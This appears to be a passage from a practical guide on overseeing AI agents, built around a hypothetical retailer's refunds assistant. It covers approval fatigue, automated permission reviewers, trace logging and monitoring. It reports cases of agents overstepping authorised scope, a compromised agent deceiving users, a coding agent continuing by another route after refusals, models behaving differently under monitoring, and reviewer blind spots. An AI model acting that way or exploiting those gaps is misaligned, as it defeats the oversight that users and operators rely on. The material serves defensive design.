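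The fraud-check rule stops a failed database lookup from passing as clearance. The engine should look for a result code that the fraud-checking software sets only after a successful lookup, and ignore any sentence the fraud agent writes. It must also check that the order number and amount match those that were cleared. Otherwise, the assistant could get clearance for a 5-euro refund and use it for a 50-euro one.

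All three rules return yes or no, so the retailer doesn't need scores or a formula to combine them. Before enforcing the rules, it should run them for a few weeks in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend. The head of refunds can then read a sample of the flagged cases and correct any rule that mostly catches honest customers. Each log entry should record which version of the rules was in force, or nobody will be able to explain the decision after the rules change.

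The retailer must also decide what happens when the engine fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if an organisation depends on the engine for its legal guarantees, no action should run without it. For the refunds assistant, that means every payment becomes a draft until the engine is working again. A one-day outage would leave staff with about 700 small refunds to check, which would take 12 hours. That is tolerable, and would cost much less than letting anyone who noticed the outage claim refunds unchecked for a day.

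## Choosing which actions a person must approve

When a refund breaks a rule, the policy engine often turns it into a draft for staff, which helps only if staff can tell a bad draft from a good one. Approval is for refunds that pass every written rule but still need a person's judgement, as in the empty box case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished output, so this judgement, like the engine's checks, has to come before the action runs.

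According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person placed at the right point also needs an independent basis for judgement, and their refusal must stop the action. A clerk who reads only the assistant's summary of a claim, such as "eligible, fraud check passed", has no independent basis for judging it.

### How approval fails

People review requests poorly when they get too many, when the requests contain too little information, or when approving becomes a habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts because the alternative was answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks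 routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. The true figures are probably higher, since few people like to admit this.

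More than three quarters of the same people still looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Their attention therefore goes to requests that stand out, which is a problem for the invented retailer because a fraudulent refund usually looks just like the forty honest ones before it.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed evidence on approval fatigue to explain why Claude Code would start in auto mode by default. In auto mode, an AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions instead of the user.

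Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove they had stopped reading the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% if one action in 500 were harmful, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users' settings are stronger evidence, since 62% had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

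To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage.

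Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Fatigue explains only part of why testers let dangerous commands through. Testers who had seen few prompts still let through about 83% of them, so reducing the number of prompts would not have prevented most of the failures.

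Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have made almost no difference. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate. Together, testers and auto mode would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands the software misses may also be hard for people to recognise.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode.

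This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share involving serious harm would fall even if serious harm were just as common.

### How the automated reviewer decides

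As agents do more, people cannot review everything by hand. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that the volume of AI-generated work forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the review to more AI agents. Claude Code's auto mode hands the review to AI. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

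Anthropic described the design in March. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the reviewer. A quick first stage allows or blocks each action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

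The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. The retailer's clerk, by contrast, would usually have little besides the assistant's explanation.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the complete system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage is a deliberate tradeoff that lets through more overstepping in order to block fewer harmless actions.

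With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The refunds assistant's reviewer could make the same mistake when a customer writes "the shop promised me a refund", if nobody has told it whose promises count.

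Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes tests that Anthropic commissioned, in which auto mode stopped most simulated attacks and no prompt injection succeeded. It also describes a working attack, not in the test set, that an outside researcher later reported.

### Objections to the comparison

Anthropic sells the product it tested and benefits when people let it run for longer. A research vendor recorded the testers' choices, which helps, but Anthropic chose the question and published the results. The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He prefers to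 keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

The testers had no stake in the systems they were protecting. A developer whose own database is at risk, or a clerk who has to explain a missing 400 euros to the head of refunds, might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual.

The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 89% is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include one for those sessions.

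Approving actions in coding may differ from approving them in other work. A dangerous shell command can be a line of symbols that even professionals read slowly. A clerk can easily read "refund 400 euros to this customer" but cannot tell from the wording whether the refund is fraudulent.

The experiment shows how poorly people do when they click through prompts in the middle of other work. It doesn't show that careful review is useless, nor does Anthropic say so. In March it wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

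### Independent studies of people

In two independent experiments, people did better than Anthropic's testers, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Some were mild, and 88% of this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

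In a second group, a model handled the actions that looked safe and sent people only ten to review, including all seven that overstepped. People in this group blocked no more of the overstepping actions (53.9%) than the first group did. This suggests that fewer prompts alone won't make people attentive, although the drop from 18 prompts to ten is small compared with the number a person might see in a working day.

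*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what an approval request should contain. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

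They divided 80 volunteers among four screens, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
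| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. Organising them seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People took about twice as long with the better screens as with the bare prompt, and they refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

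With a bare description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, against 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. If frequency is the reason, a clerk who meets one bad refund in 500 will do worse than the people in either experiment.

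People's confidence does not show how well they are overseeing an agent. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, including one in which they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found that many failed to notice when a compromised agent was deceiving them. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check for accuracy.

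### Independent studies of automated reviewers

Automated reviewers have done much worse in independent tests than in Anthropic's own. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Its auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer never received file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. It missed 70% of the bad actions it did judge and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's figures to the very different workload.

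Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a simpler explanation for many of the misses, which is that the limits on the agent were never stated. They tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same ambiguous tasks, and the three approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key permitted deleting only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a careful person would have had to guess or ask.

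Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions. The miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer harmless actions. Using a stronger model had not reliably helped. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope written down, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a company's own rules seldom are. Even so, an owner with limited time would probably achieve much more by writing down what the agent may touch than by looking for a better reviewer.

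Written limits work only if the reviewer can tell whether an action falls within them. A command to cancel job 4417, for example, doesn't show whose job it is. Even with the scope written down, reviewers in a common test procedure missed 60% of the wrong cancellations. They missed only 4% once they received the results of the agent's earlier lookups. Anthropic withholds those results because they might contain planted instructions. The retailer can avoid most of this conflict by giving its reviewer facts directly from the order database, such as the amount paid and the date of return, in fixed fields that customers can't write in.

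*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the effects to a reviewer, which then decides whether to keep or discard the result. On a benchmark in which harmless-looking tools hid damaging code, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. The system blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. Without the report of effects, the same reviewer blocked 62% of them because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

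A company can't do a trial run of a real payment this way, because the money would actually be sent. But the payment service could calculate a preview for both the reviewer and the clerk, showing the total refunded on the order and the amount remaining.

### The refunds assistant with borrowed rates

The hypothetical assistant takes 10,000 consequential actions a week, of which 20 are harmful. The table applies rates from these studies to that workload and shows how much the answer depends on which rates the retailer uses.

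| Whose rates | Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped, of 20 | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Automated | about 17 | about 40 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | People clicking through prompts | about 3 | not reported |
| Yan | People asked about every action | about 12 | about 590 |
| Hossain and colleagues | People with a bare description | about 9 | about 830 |
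| Hossain and colleagues | People shown the combined consequence | about 15 | about 1,410 |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code's reviewer, vague request | about 7 | about 4,200 |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code's reviewer, written scope | about 18 | about 200 |

The retailer has to measure its own rates on its own claims, because none of these figures is a forecast. The reviewers in Claude Code judge commands, and nobody has tuned them to recognise a dishonest complaint. Yang and colleagues chose tasks that were hard to judge, while most of the retailer's actions are lookups and routine messages that no sensible reviewer would block. People who expect half the requests to be bad will also refuse more good ones than a clerk would.

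The March figures suggest that it would be useful to have a clerk check only the actions the automated reviewer blocks. If it blocked 57 actions a week, 17 of them harmful, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than ten hours, compared with 167 for checking every action. Nearly one in three of the actions the clerk checked would be harmful, so the work would be much less numbing.

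The clerk's main job would then be to release the blocked refunds of the 40 honest customers, but the clerk could also release the wrong ones. At the 55% rate of unsafe approvals that Hossain and colleagues found with a bare description, the clerk would let through nine of the 17 harmful actions that the software had caught. At a rate of 24%, the clerk would let through four.

### Few approvals, in the right places

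*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software first blocks actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the remainder to a person. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands and let auto mode judge the rest, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. One of them still checks each code review that Claude writes on his behalf before it goes out.

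The head of refunds should settle as many types of action as possible in advance, as "always" or "never", rather than put every doubtful one in the "ask me" group. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person is busier. A third set of Yan's participants wrote their own standing rules for four categories of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When those requests arrived, they approved 67% of the ones that overstepped.

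For the refunds assistant, a person would still have to approve refunds above 50 euros, small refunds that follow a recent account change, and anything the automated reviewer blocks. That makes at most about 1,160 requests a week, or 165 a day. Four clerks on duty would each see about 41 a day, fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. At two minutes per request, the work would take about 39 hours a week. If the assistant's record supports it, the retailer could later shrink the queue by letting the assistant pay somewhat larger refunds without approval once the warehouse has scanned the returned goods.

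Approving a whole plan suits disputed claims. If a customer returns three shirts and one is torn, the clerk could approve one plan to refund two shirts, decline the third and send a particular message, instead of approving each step separately. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so people evidently do engage with them. But some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, so the figure doesn't show that people catch harmful plans at that rate.

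If the assistant changes the amount, the order or the recipient after the clerk approves a plan, the policy engine should void the approval and request a new one. A payment above 50 euros needs its own approval if its amount was unknown when the clerk approved the plan. If nobody answers a request, the assistant should not pay.

### What the approver needs

Hossain and colleagues suggest that an approval screen should restate the user's original limits, show the exact action the system recorded, state its combined effect, and link each claim to its evidence. Salerno and colleagues would add whether anyone can undo the action, and how. For one of the retailer's drafts, the screen might read: "This pays 240 euros and brings refunds on this 400-euro order to 400 euros. The warehouse has not scanned a return. The bank can't recall the payment." A clerk could check each statement with one click.

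The screen should not recommend an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers using either of the two fuller screens still approved seven of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a link across several earlier steps. The policy engine is better suited to these cases because it tracks the whole run.

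The same work lists conditions for approvers. They must know that they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Overruling it must not count against them under a speed target. This last condition is the easiest to break by accident. If the retailer ranks its clerks by drafts released per hour, it rewards them for releasing drafts without reading them.

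A refusal should also do more than block one tool call. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The clerk therefore needs two buttons, one to refuse this refund as drafted and one to stop the assistant from taking any further action on the claim.

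The retailer also should not treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may keep approving because they are tired or facing deadlines, not because they have a settled preference.

### Testing the approvers

Attentive and inattentive clerks both approve nearly everything, so an approval rate can't show whether anyone is paying attention. Planting cases known to be bad can show this, and Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. A retailer could tick both boxes even if its clerks stopped only 5% of bad refunds.

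Suppose the retailer makes one draft in 50 a fake, or about 23 a week. It builds them from past frauds and mistakes, changes the details, and spreads them across the day so that it can compare clerks' accuracy at the start and end of a shift. The payment service has to recognise the fakes and block payment even if a clerk approves them. The clerks should know that tests happen, but not which drafts are tests. Some planted drafts should be unusual but legitimate, because otherwise a clerk could score well by refusing everything odd.

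If the clerks catch 45 of the first 60 bad fakes, their catch rate is 75%, with a plausible range of about 63% to 84%. The retailer can use this rate to estimate how many harmful refunds the clerks miss. If they stopped six real ones in the same period, there were probably about eight, and two got through. The retailer can also use the catch rate to correct the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate, which was calculated as if reviewers noticed every failure.

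Sixty cases shared among four clerks is only 15 each, too few to rank them fairly. A low result more likely means that the screen hides something or the queue is too long, so the retailer should fix those first. The planted fakes also bias the result, because they make bad drafts more common than usual, which probably keeps clerks more alert. That is a reason to keep planting them permanently, since the alertness measured in a one-off test would fade afterwards.

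The retailer should test the automated reviewer with the same fakes, and retest it whenever its model changes. It should also decide in advance what catch rate is too low. If clerks catch fewer than half the fakes, for example, the retailer should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and lower the largest refund the assistant may draft until the rate recovers.

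## Recording and monitoring what agents do

When a bad refund gets past the policy engine and the clerks, the retailer has to find out what happened and whether it is happening more often. That requires software that records each run as it happens, and a person or program that reads enough of the records to notice a change.

### What a trace must hold

A trace should let someone who didn't watch a run reconstruct it without relying on the agent's own account, which may be plausible but wrong.

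| What to record | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| Version of the agent and of the model | Whether the fault began with an update |
| Instructions in force | What the retailer had told the agent to do |
| Data the agent read | Whether it acted on wrong facts or planted text |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | What the agent did, and whether the call succeeded |
| Each rule decision, with the version of the rules | Why the policy engine allowed or blocked the action |
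| Each approval, with what the approver saw | Whether that person had a fair chance to spot the problem |
| Outcome | Whether the action did harm |

For the invented refunds assistant, the trace of one small refund might look like this:

| Time | Step | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Run 20714 starts | Assistant version 3.2, instructions version 18, customer C-5521 |
| 10:14:04 | Model proposes a lookup | Model requested, and exact model version that replied |
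| 10:14:05 | Tool call: look up order | Order 8841: one shirt, 40 euros, return parcel scanned at the warehouse |
| 10:14:07 | Fraud agent replies | Result code "clear" for order 8841 and 40 euros, with a link to that agent's own steps |
| 10:14:09 | Model proposes a refund | 40 euros to the original card |
| 10:14:09 | Policy engine decides | Rules version 12: no account change in 72 hours, fraud check matches, payment allowed |
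| 10:14:09 | Approval | None required below 50 euros |
| 10:14:10 | Tool call: pay refund | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference |
| Six days later | Outcome | Warehouse staff open the parcel and find it empty |

Every step on the day of the refund looks correct. The harm appears only in the last line, which comes from the warehouse. The warehouse's software has to send the order number so that the retailer can attach the result to the right run. The retailer needs outcomes in the trace to tell whether the procedure worked, because the other entries can only show that the assistant followed it.

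The reasoning that a model writes between steps is also useful to keep. In a test that IMDA describes, Google and Singaporean agencies had a computer-use agent fill in applications for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the forms didn't need. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes treated those details as relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. That gave the testers something specific to correct in the agent's instructions. But the reasoning is also model output and may not reflect what caused the action, so an investigator should treat it as a clue and rely on the tool calls as evidence.

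### A shared format for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for recording what they do. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one step with a start and an end. Spans with the same trace number belong to the same run, and each one records which step started it, so a viewing tool can draw the run as a tree. The project's "semantic conventions" standardize the field names, so one monitoring tool can read records from many agents.

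*How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), published by Greptime, which sells a database for storing such traces, describes how OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI grew. A working group began in April 2024 with calls to language models, and later added agents, tools, MCP connections and quality scores. MCP was a particular problem because the agent's software and the MCP server produced separate traces with nothing to link them. The newer conventions allow both to record their steps in the same trace, but only if the agent's software sends its trace ID with the request and the server uses that ID.

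OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. The two models can differ because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a specific dated version. A change in the recorded version may be the retailer's first sign that its provider has updated the model.

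The default settings leave out much of what an investigator needs. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the inputs and results of a tool call are optional and carry a warning about sensitive data, and software should not record instructions or messages unless its owner opts in. A retailer that accepted the defaults would know that its assistant called the "pay refund" tool at 10:14, but not how much it paid or to whom. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. The standard record of a tool call also has no field for the policy engine's decision or the approver's name, so the retailer has to add them.

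The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development", with no official release. A renamed field can disable an alert without anyone noticing. For example, one revision renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, and an alert that searched for the old name would have found nothing. After each upgrade, the retailer should send a fake event through the system to check that the alerts still fire.

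### Tampering, retention and privacy

The software around the agent should write the trace, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to change or delete any entry. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of problematic runs. A common technique is to put a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, however, so the retailer should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the team, such as its auditor. Even then, the fingerprints can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

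A log that nobody can delete conflicts with privacy. Customers who complain about a late parcel sometimes mention illnesses, divorces and funerals, and none of that should sit in a database for a decade. The retailer can keep the steps, times, amounts, versions and decisions for years, and encrypt each customer's messages under a separate key. Destroying a customer's key makes their messages unreadable but leaves the chain of fingerprints intact.

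The retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to discover harm. If the retailer deletes messages after 30 days and a slow rise in bad refunds takes five months to show, most of the evidence will be gone before anyone looks for it. Six months would be a reasonable starting point for messages, unless the law requires keeping logs longer. Some defaults are much longer. According to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, an Anthropic interface for corporate customers gives access to full transcripts of employees' coding sessions, including prompts, commands and file edits, and keeps them for six years unless the customer changes the setting.

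### Why the model provider can't keep the record

A retailer can't assume that the company supplying its model already has all this. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API into sessions, as its study of tool calls showed. Each request contains the instructions and whatever earlier conversation the customer's software includes, but it doesn't have to identify the run it belongs to. A single account may have thousands of runs, each of which may produce hundreds of requests.

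The provider sees only what passes through the model. It may see the assistant propose a refund, but not whether the payment went through, whether a clerk approved it, or whether the parcel was empty. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on linking requests without compromising privacy. Until there is a way to do this, the deployer has to keep the trace, because no other party has all the information.

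### What to monitor

The broadest survey of monitoring is NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which sorts monitoring into six categories and records what practitioners find hard about each.

The report draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One of the first two workshops had 33 people from federal agencies, and the other had 26 outside experts. The third had 157 participants, including companies that build or host models, companies that deploy them, independent evaluators and academics. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. The literature review started with 23 papers and added others by following citations and participants' suggestions.

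| Category | What it covers | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues report | How it could affect the refunds assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare against are often late, costly or missing | Nobody reports an overpayment |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across many systems | The payment service and the fraud agent keep separate logs |
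| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Surveys are ignored or attract mainly unhappy users | Customers who received too much don't reply |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it is being monitored | The assistant handles test claims better than real ones |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Rules change and differ between countries | Refund rights depend on where the customer lives |
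| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case | Customers who write in broken English get slightly fewer refunds |

Some gaps affected all six categories. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods and better ways for companies to share information about incidents. They also had trouble setting a baseline, so they couldn't say how large a change should trigger action. Workshop participants discussed human factors proportionally more than the papers did, and security less. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected human factors.

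The report is a good checklist but weak evidence of how serious each problem is. It collects expert opinions from the first half of 2025, before agents were making purchases for millions of consumers, and it doesn't measure how often any gap leads to harm or test a remedy. Its most useful point for the retailer is its warning against monitoring only what is easy to count. A dashboard of response times and model costs would cover operations but almost nothing in the other five categories.

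### Measures for the refunds assistant

As the assistant gains powers, the retailer adds measures and keeps the earlier ones:

| Stage | Measure | Who looks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions | Share of sampled answers that match the refund policy | Refunds staff | Weekly, and the day after any change of policy |
| 2. Looks up orders | Attempts to read the record of anyone but the logged-in customer | Security team | Automatic alert at once |
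| 3. Drafts refunds | Share of drafts that clerks change or refuse, and share of planted fakes they catch | Head of refunds | Weekly |
| 4. Consults the fraud agent | Drafts with no completed fraud check for the same order and amount | Fraud team | Automatic check on every run, weekly review of failures |
| 5. Pays refunds | Number and value of payments in the past hour | Staff on duty | Automatic alert within minutes |
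| 5. Pays refunds | Harmful actions in a reviewed sample | Head of refunds | Weekly |
| 5. Pays refunds | Payments the retailer later reversed or tried to recover | Finance | Weekly, with a final count after three months |

Several of these numbers are easy to misread. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. But clerks may correct fewer drafts because they have stopped reading them, so the table lists corrections in the same row as the share of planted fakes that clerks catch.

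Finance may not reverse a bad refund until someone opens the returned parcel, so last week's refunds will always seem better than those from three months ago. Finance should compare weeks at the same age, for example by counting how many of each week's refunds it reversed within 30 days.

### Automatic alerts

IMDA describes three types of alert. The first is triggered at a fixed threshold, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. The second uses statistics to find unusual behaviour, and the third uses one agent to monitor another. IMDA suggests deciding in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until a person has looked into it.

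Fixed thresholds are simple and good at catching bursts. The retailer's 5,000 small refunds a week come to about 30 an hour. If they arrived at random at a steady rate, an hour with more than 50 would occur by chance about twice a year, so an alert at that level would rarely be a false alarm. Real refunds don't arrive at a steady rate, so the software should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and someone should raise the threshold before a sale.

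The same alert would never detect a slow decline. If harmful actions doubled from 20 a week to 40, the extra 20 would be hard to notice among thousands of ordinary refunds. Finding them requires judging individual runs, and the obvious way to judge 10,000 actions a week is with a language model.

### Models that grade traces

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way. IT Brief Australia, a trade news site, reports that the company's model-based monitor checked tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to people for review, and many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. None reached the highest level, meant for cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor mostly checks runs after the agent has acted, though OpenAI hopes a faster version could check actions beforehand.

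A thousand alerts in five months is few enough for people to read. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but it covers only cases that someone happened to notice, so we can't tell how many the monitor and employees both missed.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) looked for such missed cases in randomly generated test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They compared the results of the automatic quality check with the findings of people who read the full transcripts. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

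Most of the defects that got through depended on a combination of several messages. In one scenario, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a grader has to check the allergy against the contents of the cart. A grader that scores only the tone of the final reply will miss the danger.

The grading model had, however, written a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, but the scoring form offered only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The scores had no effect, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or failed a fixed test. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result of zero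 therefore reflects how the company had connected its software more than what the model could detect. The retailer could avoid this by listing its own kinds of harm on the form, such as "wrong amount" and "paid before the fraud check", and connecting each to an alert. But a grader that comments on 57% of conversations is a useful filter only if most of its comments are right.

Other studies report much better grading when the criteria are explicit. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model that received a list of subgoals for each task agreed closely with a human rater, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.84 and 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a model and human judges labelled 245 runs by computer-use agents for whether the agent had recognised an inherited error. They agreed on 92.2%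 of the runs, with a kappa of 0.773.

A high percentage of agreement can be almost meaningless when one answer is far more common. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a model on 1,917 traces, asking whether the agent's claims had support in the trace. The two agreed 77.6% of the time. But the rules found support in 20.9% of cases and the model in only 6.4%, so two graders who handed out labels at random in those proportions would have agreed 75.4% of the time:

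0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754

Kappa is the share of the remaining 24.6% that they covered, which is (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ 0.246, or about 0.09. For the retailer, a grader that marked every action harmless would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.8% of the time and miss every harmful action. The retailer should ask for the miss rate on actions it knows to be harmful and ignore the agreement rate.

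Several model judges can also agree and still be wrong, because agreement shows only that they are consistent. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) makes this point and examines a grader that penalised agents for false statements they were only reporting. If the refunds assistant wrote "the fraud agent says this order doesn't exist", such a grader could count the fraud agent's mistake against the assistant.

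Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), two anti-money-laundering specialists and a language researcher rated the same 28 traces. On one step, the researcher passed 54% of them, the junior specialist 96% and the senior specialist 68%, and their agreement was barely above chance. Before comparing a model's grades with its clerks' grades, the retailer should have two clerks grade the same runs, then rewrite any criterion on which they often disagree.

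### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a grader's error rates are known, a simple formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates the true rate of harm:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

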